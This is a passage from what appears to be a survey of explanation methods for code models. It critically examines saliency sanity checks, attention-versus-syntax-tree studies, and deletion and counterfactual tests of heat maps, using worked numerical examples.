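An explanation of a trained model should at least change when the training is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this by replacing a network's learned parameters with random ones and comparing the heat maps before and after. It also tests networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which leave nothing real to learn about the classes. If a method's maps still look convincing in these tests, they cannot be showing what the network learned.

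According to Draelos and Carin's summary of the results, plain saliency and Grad-CAM passed. Input times gradient failed, as did guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients as they pass back through the network, and its hybrid with Grad-CAM. On images, input times gradient fails because multiplying even a random gradient by a picture of a dog leaves an outline of the dog. Code has no outlines, but the embedding of a rare identifier might have a much larger norm than that of a comma, and the product could then highlight the identifier regardless of what the network had learned. Repeating the test on a code model is easy because it needs only a second copy of the model with random parameters.

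Passing the test is only weak support for a method. Grad-CAM's maps change when the trained parameters change, because it depends on them, but the example with `b` shows that it can still highlight a place the model did not use.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves around a given input, such as whether increasing a feature would raise the output. Completeness is defined above for integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others. The proof assumes that the class of possible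 models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Two functions of one variable show where the difficulty comes from. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. One model computes *x*/2, so its output rises from 0 to 1. The other model's output rises from 0 to 2 at *x* = 1, then falls to 1 at *x* = 2. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the total change in output, which is 1 for both models. But a small increase in *x* from 2 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The attribution can't show this difference, however it is computed, because completeness makes it the same for both models.

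The theorem does not cover attention weights or Grad-CAM because they lack completeness. In the worked example, Grad-CAM's scores add up to 6, but the feature maps contributed 5 to the class score. Falling outside the theorem is no advantage, since these methods lack even the guarantee that the theorem shows to be insufficient. The theorem also does not rule out learning about a model's behaviour in other ways. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once a researcher has a concrete question, running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs can answer it better than many elaborate attribution methods.

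## Comparing heat maps with program structure

A parser determines exactly how a program's tokens fit together, so researchers can check an attention map against a fixed standard. They treat each strong attention weight as a prediction that two tokens are related, then compare these predictions with the links in the syntax tree or data-flow graph. Precision is the share of predicted links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the map predicts. These scores measure only whether attention follows program structure, not whether the map explains an output.

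### A five-token example

Under a common rule, two tokens are related if they have the same parent in the syntax tree. The parser tree-sitter, which several of the studies below use, gives every token its own leaf. In the line `v = max_value - min_value`, `v` and `=` therefore share the assignment node as their parent, while `max_value`, `-` and `min_value` share the subtraction node. That makes four related pairs, or eight links if each direction counts separately. The table gives invented weights for one attention head, with each row showing where one token's attention goes.

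| From | `v` | `=` | `max_value` | `-` | `min_value` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `v` | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| `=` | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| `max_value` | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| `-` | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| `min_value` | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

If we exclude each token's attention to itself, a threshold of 0.3 leaves four links, each from a token to the next one. Three are real, and the fourth is not, because it joins `=` to `max_value`, which have different parents. Precision is 75% and recall is three out of eight, or 38%. A threshold of 0.05 leaves eleven links, of which seven are real, so precision falls to 64% and recall rises to 88%. The F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rises from 0.50 to 0.74 for the same attention head.

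### Strong agreement or poor coverage

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan and colleagues (2022) measured precision for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on 5,000 code snippets. Precision here is the share of a head's strong attention links that join tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. They counted a link as strong if its weight was above 0.3, a threshold taken from a study of protein models, and left testing its effect to future work. They skipped heads with fewer than 100 strong links. The best head in CodeBERT, in layer 11, reached 67.25%, and the best in GraphCodeBERT, in layer 12, reached 59%. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers.

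Each figure is the best result among up to 144 heads. Wan and colleagues did not compare them with a simple baseline, such as links drawn at random, so it is hard to judge whether 67% is high. Precision also does not count the links a head misses.

Anand, Verma and colleagues measured recall as well as precision in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They tested models of 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs and found that a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of attention values. Precision was high at that threshold, but recall was very low. For most heads, a threshold of 0.05 gave the best F-score. Even at that threshold, the best heads covered only 30 to 40% of syntactic links and around half of data-flow links.

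Much of the loss at the 0.3 threshold occurs because the weights in a row sum to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a function of 300 tokens, that is at most 1% of the weights, whatever the model has learned. This limits recall. In a list of ten numbers, for example, the brackets, commas and numbers are 21 tokens under one parent, so each token has 20 related tokens. A single head can predict at most three of those links at 0.3, and at most 19 at 0.05. The lower threshold is still selective, since Anand and colleagues report that only 1.62% of CodeBERT's weights exceed it.

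The figure of 30 to 40% comes from one head per layer, the one with the highest F-score, and a link missing from that head may be present in another. The low figure therefore shows that no single head contains most of the syntax tree, though most of the tree may still be spread across several heads. Combining all the heads would raise recall but also add many links between unrelated tokens.

### Does attention to the next token explain the high scores?

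Anand and colleagues attributed the high precision to heads that mostly attend to the next token. Such a head can achieve high precision without encoding syntax if neighbouring tokens are usually related. In layer 9 of CodeBERT, the head with the best precision followed this pattern, while the head with the best F-score had a more varied one. Anand and colleagues wrote that a token is always syntactically related to the next one unless a line break separates them. Under the same-parent rule, this is often true but not always, as `=` and `max_value` show.

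Their syntax graph includes adjacent tokens, but Wan and colleagues state in a footnote that they exclude pairs that are adjacent in the text. In the example, this leaves `max_value` and `min_value` as the only related pair. The footnote is attached to the function that decides whether two tokens are related, and the formula still counts every strong link in the total. All four strong links at 0.3 would therefore be wrong, and precision would be 0% instead of 75%. If Wan and colleagues also removed adjacent pairs from the total, no strong links would remain to score.

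If Wan and colleagues followed their written definition, attention to the next token either lowered the score or was left out of it, so it cannot have produced the 67.25%. Their analysis of how much each head's weights vary between inputs also suggests this, since it classed the best head in layer 11 as responding to content, unlike a head in layer 2 that follows position. But the software behind a result can differ from the published formula, and only a rerun with adjacent pairs explicitly removed would show whether it did so here in a way that affected the score. The objection about recall applies in either case.

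The two studies also disagree about depth. Anand and colleagues found that the deeper layers of encoders such as CodeBERT covered fewer links, although encoder-decoder models did not show this decline. Both results could be correct, because a deep head may put a few very large weights on related tokens and almost no weight on the rest, which gives high precision at a threshold of 0.3 and low recall at 0.05. A claim about the best layer is therefore meaningful only if the author states the threshold and the measure.

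### Keywords and identifiers

Anand and colleagues then divided tokens into identifiers and syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. They concluded that attention links tokens within each group but not between the groups. They based this on how many links per token they would have to add or delete to turn the attention graph into the syntax graph. This number rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2 when they included links between identifiers and syntactic tokens in the syntax graph.

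The conclusion is stronger than the measurement allows. Suppose the syntax graph gains *B* links and the attention graph already contains a share *p* of them. Those *pB* links previously counted as errors to delete, and now they match. The other (1 − *p*)*B* links are newly missing. The total changes by

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pB* = (1 − 2*p*)*B*

which is positive whenever *p* is below one half. If attention contained 40% of the new links, the number of edits would still rise by 0.2*B*. The increase therefore shows that attention contains fewer than half of these links, and not that it contains none.

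The treatment of subtokens may also count against identifiers. Anand and colleagues averaged the weights of an identifier's subtokens, which lowers the scores of long names. If the three pieces of `max_value` receive 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04, their average of 0.04 falls below the threshold, although an unsplit keyword with half their total would pass. They acknowledge that averaging can introduce minor discrepancies, but these would matter most when comparing short keywords with long names.

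### Other ways to score the match

*CAT-probing* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed threshold with quartiles. It selects the quarter of token pairs with the largest attention weights and the quarter closest together in the tree. Its score is the number of pairs in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If attention and distance were independent, 1/16 of pairs would be in both groups and 7/16 in at least one, so the score would be about 14%. Quartiles also adjust to the length of the function, unlike a fixed threshold.

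Chen and colleagues tested four models on 3,000 functions in each of four languages. GraphCodeBERT scored highest, followed by CodeBERT and then RoBERTa, an encoder trained on English. These three models ranked in the same order on summarisation, but the fourth, UniXcoder, did not fit the pattern. Scores generally fell in deeper layers, as Anand and colleagues also found for encoders. But Chen and colleagues had added links between neighbouring leaves to their trees, so adjacent tokens were always close together. A head that attends to the next token would therefore score as if it followed program structure.

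Saad and Sharma kept the 0.3 threshold but multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed for English. On Python, this raised CodeBERT's best agreement with the syntax tree from 54.8% to 83.4% in layer 2, from 38.8% to 76.7% in layer 4 and from 37.4% to 48.1% in layer 12. In layers 3 and 7, the raw weights agreed slightly better with the tree.

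These gains suggest that raw weights do not show some of the structure that a layer processes, but the comparison is uneven. Saad and Sharma rescaled the products to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold, so a value of 0.3 means 30% of the largest product, whereas a raw weight of 0.3 means 30% of one token's attention. Thresholding can therefore keep very different numbers of links for the two measures, and keeping fewer often raises precision. Comparing them at the same number of links, or at the same recall, would remove this doubt. Saad and Sharma also do not mention excluding adjacent tokens, so a positional head could account for some of the high scores in early layers.

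### Heads against a fixed offset

Such scores are easier to judge against a simple baseline. In *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared attention with a rule that always picks the token a fixed number of positions away. They extracted 43 types of syntactic relation from 18,701 Python functions, such as the relation between the target of an assignment and its value. For each relation, they chose the best attention head and checked whether its largest weight fell on the first token of the correct part, which requires no threshold. The rule could also use a different offset for each relation.

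On Python, the rule was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the best heads of CuBERT, an encoder trained on Python, and 33.1% for those of CodeBERT. The gap was wider on Java, where the rule reached 52.7%, CuBERT's best heads 39.7% and CodeBERT's 36.3%. On English grammar, CodeBERT's best heads beat the rule, 59.3% to 47.1%. The heads' weakness on code is therefore not a general failure to follow grammar.

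| Python relation | CuBERT's best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| `if` to its `else` | 92.7% | 5.7% |
| `if` to its body | 31.5% | 23.1% |
| Assignment target to value | 39.8% | 71.2% |
| Function name to arguments | 59.3% | 93.2% |

The relation between `if` and `else` is the clearest success for attention. The distance between the two keywords varies, so a fixed offset is almost useless for predicting it. But 34 of the 50 errors that Shen and colleagues examined occurred in code with nested or neighbouring `if` statements, which suggests that the head often attends to a nearby keyword without identifying which block it belongs to.

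The rule does better on assignments and calls because Python's syntax fixes the distance between the related tokens. In `target = 10`, the value is two tokens after the target. Some of the heads' errors there are also minor. In 45 of 50 errors on function calls, the head chose a bracket, and in 22 of 50 errors on assignments, it chose the equals sign. Attending to the opening bracket of a call is a reasonable way to find its arguments, but it counts as an error in the benchmark. When Shen and colleagues accepted any token in the correct part, CuBERT scored slightly higher than the rule on Python, at 64.3% to 63.6%.

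Wan and colleagues also tried a method without a threshold, in which they compared the attention distributions of neighbouring tokens and split the code where the distributions differed most. They repeated this within each piece until they had a complete tree. GraphCodeBERT's tree matched the real one with an F1 of 51.34 and CodeBERT's with 45.37. A tree that always branches to the right scored 26.36, and a random tree 16.93. Wan and colleagues report only the best layer and distance measure for each model, which favours the models, but the margin over the simple trees is large. These results are better evidence than the 67.25% figure for the claim that attention contains information about syntax.

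### Control flow and data flow

Syntax trees do not show how a program runs. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, compared attention with three other kinds of link. Control-flow links join statements that can run one after the other. Control dependence joins a condition to the statements that run only if it holds. Data dependence is data flow between whole statements. For each statement, Ma and colleagues compared attention on related tokens with attention on all others, and counted the heads in which related tokens received significantly more. These are the results for Java.

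| Model | Heads | Control flow | Control dependence | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 144 | 129 | 65 | 133 |
| UniXcoder | 144 | 99 | 50 | 23 |
| CodeT5+, encoder | 384 | 315 | 199 | 247 |
| CodeT5+, decoder | 384 | 371 | 0 | 318 |
| StarCoder (decoder) | 1,920 | 1,372 | 0 | 1,253 |

No decoder head favoured control dependence, either in Java or in C and C++. Ma and colleagues suggest that encoders need an overview of the program, while decoders mainly use what helps predict the next token. Part of the reason may be that tokens in a decoder can attend only to earlier tokens. A condition comes before the statements it controls, so it cannot attend to them. The absence of such heads therefore does not necessarily mean that decoders ignore conditions.

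The counts for the larger models are also less reliable. Ma and colleagues used more than 10,000 inputs for the smaller models but only 100 for StarCoder, CodeLlama and CodeT5+. For CodeLlama, the number of heads favouring data dependence rose from 100 on Java to 977 on C and C++, which is more than the 960 heads they attribute to the model. Counting significant heads does not show how large the preference is, and with thousands of inputs even a tiny preference can be significant.

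### Which kinds of token receive weight

Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, grouped tokens by type to see which types attract the most attention. They trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for three tasks and recorded the attention from each output token to the input. They expected names to matter most for summaries and structure to matter most for translation from Java to C#, and CodeBERT's scores matched both expectations. Structural tokens here include types, keywords and calls to other methods. When CodeBERT summarised Java, names received 63% of the attention and structural tokens 29%. The shares were 56% and 38% for code repair, and 42% and 51% for translation.

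These percentages are rates per token, because the researchers divided each group's attention by its size. In Java summaries, the method's own name scored 39%, and the leftover group of punctuation, constants and other tokens scored 7.5%. Multiplying the rates by the number of tokens in each group reverses the order, giving the method name about 7% of the total attention and the leftover group about 47%. Both calculations are legitimate, but it would be false to say that 39% of the model's attention goes to the method name. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues also say that their choice of groups was subjective.

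They read the agreement with their expectations as a sign that the models learn what they should, but their own results give reason to doubt this. On Python summaries, GraphCodeBERT gave names, the expected kind of token, a higher attention score than CodeBERT did (75% against 68%). Yet its summaries were far worse, with a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap with a reference text) of 4.21 against 19.06.

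Gradient scores rank token types partly differently from attention weights. *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (2023) applied a gradient-based version of SHAP to CodeT5, CodeT5+ and CodeReviewer. Identifiers and keywords scored consistently higher than operators and separators. In the attention study, keywords were among the lowest-scoring groups on every task. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but they make it hard to defend a general claim that code models rely on keywords or ignore them.

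Even within one model, the ranking of tokens depends on which attention weights the researcher uses. *LEANCODE* (2025) distinguishes three kinds: attention among all input tokens, attention from the opening marker (which a classifier uses for its decision), and attention from a decoder to its encoder. It reports that a token's score depends noticeably on its position in the code. A method name always comes near the start, so some of its high score may be due to its position.

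### Larger models

Work on larger decoders has mostly moved away from same-parent links, partly because decoders concentrate attention on tokens that a syntax tree does not contain. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) examined models including CodeLlama-7B and found attention highly concentrated in every layer except the first, where it was fairly even. Apart from tokens that attract attention regardless of content, the line break received the most, and the study describes it as an anchor that compresses the line before it. A comparison with the tree would not count this attention as a match, although collecting a line's content at its end could be a useful way to process code.

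Decoders also have limited recall because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In `v = max_value - min_value`, the weight from `max_value` to `min_value` must be zero because `min_value` comes later. If the syntax graph counts every link in both directions, as Wan and colleagues' formula does, a perfect decoder head can reach at most 50% recall. The largest model that Anand and colleagues tested, the 3.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, is a decoder, and they report that its deeper layers barely encode code relations. Because CodeGen differs from the smaller models in design as well as size, its low score is weak evidence that larger models represent less structure.

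*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) shows how much the direction in which a model reads code can matter. It tested whether embeddings reveal a variable's role, such as holding the largest value so far, and whether they change when an edit alters that role. In an assignment, the variable's name often comes before the expression that determines its role. Accuracy on edited programs was between 0.495 and 0.594, close to guessing, for embeddings taken at the name, and between 0.790 and 0.915 for those taken at the end of the statement. A researcher who tested only the embeddings at the name would wrongly conclude that the models had missed the edit.

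*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) comes closest to repeating the earlier comparisons, and it improves on them in two ways. Its score adds up all the attention from a variable's use to its definitions, so it needs no threshold. It also tests the effect of switching off the eight highest-scoring heads, which harmed the model's ability to fill in missing variables far more than switching off eight random heads. This is evidence that the model uses those heads, and agreement with a data-flow graph alone could not provide it.

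Averaging attention across heads may hide much of what matters in such models. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) measured how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct divided its attention between code and instructions while predicting the output of obfuscated programs. A correction that improved the model's robustness concentrated attention to the code in a smaller group of late heads, rather than increasing it in all of them, and left other heads more sensitive to the instructions.

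### From "not in the map" to "not understood"

Anand and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from the missing links. In one example, the keyword `if` attended to `is` but not to the variable `ignore` in the same condition. They argued that a model with such gaps does not understand how to evaluate the condition, and so cannot work out which path the program will take. They interpreted their tests of embeddings in the same way. Because the gaps appeared across model designs, sizes and training methods, they suggested that transformers could be fundamentally limited on coding tasks.

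Attention weights alone do not show what a model understands, partly because information can take an indirect route. If `is` attends to `ignore` in one layer and `if` attends to `is` in the next, then `if` can receive information about `ignore` without attending to it directly. Attention maps also leave out the feed-forward blocks in each layer. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn while a language model carried out syntactic transformations. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the effect.

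In experiments on English, Timkey (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, disrupted the attention heads that link verbs most closely to their subjects. The syntactic information remained available through other routes. A link missing from one head, or even from all the heads that usually contain it, therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

Inferring a head's function from its attention pattern is also unsafe. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studied models of about a billion parameters and selected heads whose attention seemed to suit the task of recalling the city paired with a name. In Pythia, removing the selected group raised accuracy by 37.4 percentage points. Those heads mainly attended to the start of the text, and their attention to the right answer was a side effect. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic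 Code Completion* (2025) found that two heads that contributed strongly to the correct closing brackets had similar attention patterns but different functions.

Attention maps sometimes do show the mechanism a model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that in small transformers trained on nested brackets, each closing bracket attended sharply to its opening partner. Cutting attention links confirmed that the networks relied on them. This test made the finding convincing, because the match between the map and the grammar had only suggested which links to cut.

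Anand and colleagues' results fit poorly with the idea that low coverage of program structure limits coding ability. CodeRL, which was trained with feedback from tests, wrote better programs than its base model, but its attention covered no more of the program's structure. Larger models also performed better on benchmarks while covering less. Anand and colleagues attributed this to memorisation and shortcuts. Another explanation is that coverage by a single head does not measure what a model needs to write code.

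## Testing heat maps by changing the input

A heat map can match the syntax tree even if the highlighted tokens had no effect on the output. A more direct test is to change those tokens and run the model again. If they mattered, deleting them should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should change it little (sufficiency).

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a model assigns to its original answer for the input *x*, and let *R* be the highlighted tokens.

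comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R* alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. For example, a toy detector reads the call `strcpy(buf, input)`. It starts with a score of −2 and adds 3 for `strcpy`, 1 for `buf` and 1 for `input`. The whole call has a score of *s* = 3, which the logistic function 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns into a probability of 0.95 that the code is vulnerable.

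| Highlighted token | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| `buf` | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

A map that highlights `strcpy` does better on both measures. A map that highlights all three tokens does even better, with a comprehensiveness of 0.83 and a perfect sufficiency of 0, but it doesn't show which tokens matter. Comparisons are therefore fair only if the maps highlight the same amount, and they should include a map that highlights tokens at random.

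A map can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier example of a function with two unsafe `strcpy` calls, either call alone gives the maximum score, so a map that highlights just one has perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of 0. If a detector needs two pieces of evidence together, highlighting one gives high comprehensiveness but poor sufficiency.

### Deleting statements from sorting programs

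In *AutoFocus*, Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019) compared attention scores with the effects of deleting statements, using 1,023 Java programs that implement ten sorting algorithms. They trained a graph network to identify the algorithm and added an attention layer just before the final prediction. This layer weights each node of the program and passes the weighted sum of the node embeddings to the classifier. A statement's attention score is the sum of its nodes' weights. Bui and colleagues then deleted statements and recorded how the network's confidence in the correct algorithm changed.

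The average correlation between attention and the effect of deletion was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26 across programs. The abstract mentions more than 1,000 programs, but most were used for training, and the correlation comes from about 200 test programs. The published formula mistakenly subtracts the original confidence from the new one. Important statements would then receive negative values, and a positive correlation would mean the opposite of what Bui and colleagues concluded. They presumably used the size of the drop in confidence.

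A correlation of 0.65 is much higher than the agreement that Jain and Wallace found between attention and deletion on film reviews. One possible reason is that the attention layer comes at the end of the network, so its weights affect the prediction more directly than those inside CodeBERT do. Statement length may also contribute. A long loop contains many nodes whose weights add up, and deleting it also deletes every statement nested inside it. The loop could therefore score highly on both measures just because it is big, and Bui and colleagues do not report a correlation that controls for size.

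The task also favours attention. Sorting programs are short, and a few characteristic statements, such as the merging step in merge sort, can identify the algorithm. The diabetes notes on which attention did well in Jain and Wallace's experiments are similar in this respect. Vulnerability detection can be very different, because the flaw may be a missing length check, which can't be tested by deleting statements. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only algorithm classification and deleted only one statement at a time.

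### Reducing and pruning programs

Researchers can also look for tokens that are sufficient for a prediction without starting from a heat map. SIVAND, a tool by Rabin and colleagues, shrinks a program for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. It uses delta debugging, a technique for finding a small input that still triggers a bug. The algorithm cuts the program into pieces, deletes some of them and runs the model again. If the prediction is unchanged, it keeps the deletion. Otherwise it restores the pieces and tries deleting others, moving to smaller pieces when all the larger ones are needed.

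The remaining tokens are sufficient by construction, so a researcher can check how many of them a heat map also highlights. A heat map with low overlap may still be right, because several sets of tokens may be sufficient. For example, if a program has two interchangeable `strcpy` calls, the reduced program keeps only one, and a heat map that highlights the other would score zero.

Reduction is also slow because every attempted deletion requires another run of the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diet Code Is Healthy*, wanted to compare SIVAND with their own method, DietCode. SIVAND took 104 minutes on a sample of 50 Java functions. They estimated that it would need over 30,000 hours for their full test set of more than a million functions, and left it out of the comparison.

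DietCode shortens code by deleting the parts that get little attention. Zhang and colleagues averaged CodeBERT's attention weights over all layers and heads, and then over a large collection of code, to give each token and each type of statement a fixed score. DietCode first selects the statements with the most attention that roughly fit the desired length, then removes the lowest-scoring tokens from those with the least attention. The table compares this with deleting tokens at random and with keeping only the most common tokens. All three methods keep about 60% of the input. The table reports mean reciprocal rank for search, which is 1 when the correct function always comes first, and BLEU for summaries.

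| Task, with CodeBERT | Whole code | Pruned by attention | Pruned at random | Common tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java search | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Python search | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Java summaries | 18.95 | 17.29 | 15.63 | 16.13 |
| Python summaries | 19.04 | 17.08 | 16.04 | 16.55 |

Pruning by attention was best in every row, and it cut the time needed to fine-tune the model for Java search from 20.8 to 11.1 hours. However, its margin over random deletion was small, and only 0.01 on Python search.

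Even that margin may not come from attention alone. DietCode keeps or drops whole statements before it removes single tokens, whereas random deletion leaves fragments throughout the code. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two steps separately on Java, performance fell much faster with token pruning than with statement pruning. Part of DietCode's advantage could therefore come from leaving statements intact. Comparing it with a method that keeps whole statements at random would show how much.

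The experiment also differs from a deletion test because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the pruned code, so the models could learn to work without the missing tokens. The results show that the remaining tokens are useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on them. The scores are also fixed, so `public` counts equally in every function, whereas a heat map shows the weights for one function. *LEANCODE*, a successor to DietCode, reported that a token's position also has an effect, which fixed scores ignore.

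### Importance or strangeness

The main objection to deletion tests is that the output may change a lot because the new input is strange, not because the deleted part was important, as in the earlier example of deleting the minus sign from `spread`.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a code change will slow a program down. In its example, the likely cause of the slowdown is a call that fetches a data handle inefficiently. Replacing the function's return value with 5, so that the last line becomes `return await 5`, may make the model stop predicting a slowdown. That would seem to implicate the return statement, but the new line is nonsense and unlike the code the model was trained on.

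Deleting random tokens is a partial control, because it also makes programs strange. If deleting the highlighted tokens changes the output more than deleting the same number of random ones, strangeness in general cannot explain the difference. But some deletions disrupt a program more than others. Deleting a closing brace can change how a parser reads the rest of the file, while deleting a word from a comment does not affect parsing. A heat map that highlights braces could therefore do better than a random one even if the model does not particularly rely on them.

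Edits that keep the code grammatical reduce this problem. Bui and colleagues removed whole statements from the syntax tree, so their network always received a well-formed tree. The edited program may still not compile. In `spread`, removing the assignment leaves `return v`, which is grammatical but refers to a variable that no longer exists.

### Counterfactual programs

Cito and colleagues replace tokens instead of deleting them. Their method hides one or more tokens and generates plausible substitutes with a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in code. It then runs the classifier on each new version. If the prediction changes, the substitution is a counterfactual explanation. Otherwise, the method adds another token to the most promising set and repeats the test. In the example above, replacing the inefficient call `genHandle` with `genSimple` removes the warning. This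 substitution points to the call and suggests a remedy.

When a name occurs several times, the method changes every occurrence, because renaming a class in only one place would make the program nonsensical. A true counterfactual should change the correct answer as well as the classifier's prediction. Otherwise, the edit has only exposed a mistake by the classifier. The method cannot check this because the correct answer for the edited program is unknown, so Cito and colleagues assume that an accurate classifier will usually predict it correctly.

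Cito and colleagues compared replacement with a method that deletes tokens until the prediction changes, using a model that detects code changes that might spread untrusted data. They started with 30 code changes and kept only the 11 for which replacement found an explanation of five tokens or fewer. Replacement was therefore certain to explain all 11, while deletion explained seven. This selection favored replacement, and the results do not show how deletion would have done on the other 19.

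Plausible substitutes can also be wrong in ways that a language model does not detect. Some engineers who reviewed the explanations objected to calls to methods that did not exist in the class. The search takes between 30 seconds and 10 minutes per code change. Each counterfactual also describes the effect of only one substitution, so `genSimple` might remove the warning where another equally natural call would not. To test a heat map this way, a researcher would need to try several substitutes for each token, bright or dim.

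### Controlling how much remains

For English text, researchers have tried a softer form of deletion that hides tokens at random, with probabilities taken from the heat map. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding and a 20% chance of having it set to zero. In the comprehensiveness version, these chances are reversed. The test measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the change when every embedding is zero. A higher result is better in both versions.

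Huang and Chan found that a map with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which is a serious flaw in this procedure. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, a map of random scores kept 80 words on average, while maps from saliency and integrated gradients kept about 20. The random map reached 0.132 on sufficiency, better than six of the seven real methods. The exception was Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which reached 0.138 and kept 62 words.

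Huang and Chan's correction raises every score in a map to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a set target. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.29. If the target is 0.45, a power of one half gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the test keeps the same expected share of the text for every map. They repeat the test for 19 targets between 0.05 and 0.95 and combine the results.

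With this correction, random scores had the worst average on sufficiency for both models tested. Raw attention scored 0.493 against 0.427 for random on Llama, and 0.461 against 0.365 on Mistral-7B. On comprehensiveness, attention did about as well as random scores, with 0.768 against 0.779 on Llama and 0.507 against 0.499 on Mistral. Attention's lower average on Llama is due to a single dataset of reading-comprehension questions, and it beat random scores on three of the other four datasets. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that deleting the tokens with the most attention does more damage than deleting random ones.

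The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the original objection still applies. An embedding of zeros does not correspond to any token, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

### Training models on incomplete inputs

Another way to answer the objection is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which was trained to restore text in which a varying share of the tokens had been replaced with a mask symbol. Masking a token therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on, which makes the effect on the output easier to interpret. This helps only with models trained in this way, so it does not validate a deletion test on CodeBERT or on a decoder trained only on complete text.

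In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing model instead. They fine-tuned codeparrot-small, a decoder with 110 million parameters, on Python with half of the tokens missing. Their method, CodeQ, then works in the opposite direction to SIVAND. To explain a generated token, it starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds whichever earlier token most increases the generated token's probability, until the model makes the same prediction as before. For an `else`, it selected `if`, a line break and several less obvious tokens such as `self`. But the explanation applies to the fine-tuned model, and the original might have relied on other tokens.

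Khati and colleagues grouped the selected tokens by type and concluded that the model relies on shallow features such as indentation and punctuation far more than on program logic. In one set of prompts, punctuation appeared in the explanations about 36,600 times on average, conditionals 328 times and loops 261 times. But code contains far more punctuation than loops, and the counts are not adjusted for this. The median probabilities for each type suggest the reverse order, with 0.092 for loops, 0.070 for conditionals and 0.058 for punctuation. The model may therefore rely more heavily on loop tokens when they occur, and use them less often because they are rare.

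They also report that grouping tokens into types cut the entropy of the explanations, a measure of their unpredictability, by about half. They take this as evidence that the types capture real structure in the model's reasoning. But merging categories never increases entropy, and merging thousands of tokens into a few dozen arbitrary groups would also reduce it sharply.

### Scoring parts of a prompt

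Generated code raises a further difficulty because the output is a whole program rather than a single probability. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool that compares complete outputs. It divides a written prompt into phrases, or a function into its signature and top-level statements. It then removes different combinations of these parts, generates a new output each time and measures its similarity to the original output. For code, the similarity measure accounts for wording, syntax and data flow.

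As in SHAP, each part's score is its average effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a prompt has two parts, "sort the list" and "in descending order". The similarity to the original output is 0 with neither part, 0.6 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 1 with both. Adding "sort the list" raises the similarity by 0.6 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, so its score is 0.7. The other phrase adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its score is 0.3. Scoring parts instead of tokens keeps the calculation manageable, since eight parts have only 256 combinations, while 200 tokens have 2²⁰⁰. The method also works on closed models because it uses only their outputs.

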